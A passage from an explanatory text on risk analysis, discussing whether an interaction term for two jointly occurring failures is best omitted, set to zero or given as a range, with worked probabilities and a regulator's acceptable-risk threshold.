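With no joint states on record, the estimate depends entirely on the prior. Uneventful joint states reduce both analysts' estimates by the same factor, so the gap shrinks in percentage points, but the worried analyst's estimate is still 40 times the sceptic's in every column. An analyst who published only one row would hide this disagreement, and readers might mistake a personal judgement for a finding.

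### Whether to leave the term out, set it to zero or give a range

The total risk is the sum of the risks from the separate routes plus the excess, so leaving the excess out gives the same total as setting it to zero. Anyone who uses that total is relying on an excess of zero, even if the analyst didn't intend to make a claim about it. In the running example, the total is 0.010 with the excess left out and 0.013 assuming independence. When the contrast is positive, zero is the lowest value the excess can take.

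Zero is sometimes the right value, for example when the estimate for a route already includes the interaction, as Carlsmith's apparently does. If the contrast could easily be negative, zero lies within its range and is a reasonable central guess.

The main objection to a range is that it can be too wide to use. A campaigner can quote the top and a company the bottom, without either having to produce evidence. Taking the midpoint doesn't solve this. In the example, the midpoint is 0.025, which is the average if every joint probability from 0 to 0.10 is equally likely, and that assumption is itself a prior. A single figure is no better supported than the range, and it hides the disagreement.

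The width of the range between the lower and upper bounds matters more for some decisions than for others. Jackson and colleagues point out that setting a limit on acceptable risk may require upper bounds, while lower bounds may be enough to choose which safeguards to improve first.

If the two ends of the range lead to different decisions, the analyst can work out where the decision changes. Suppose a regulator will accept a total risk of up to 0.020. With a contrast of 0.30, the total reaches that limit when the joint state has a probability of 0.033. Since each failure has a probability of 0.10, one failure would then raise the probability of the other to about one in three. Experts who can't give an exact figure for that probability may still be able to judge whether it is above or below one in three. If catastrophe were certain in the joint state, the contrast would be 0.90 and the total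 would reach the limit at a joint probability of about 0.011, barely more than the 0.010 expected from independent failures.
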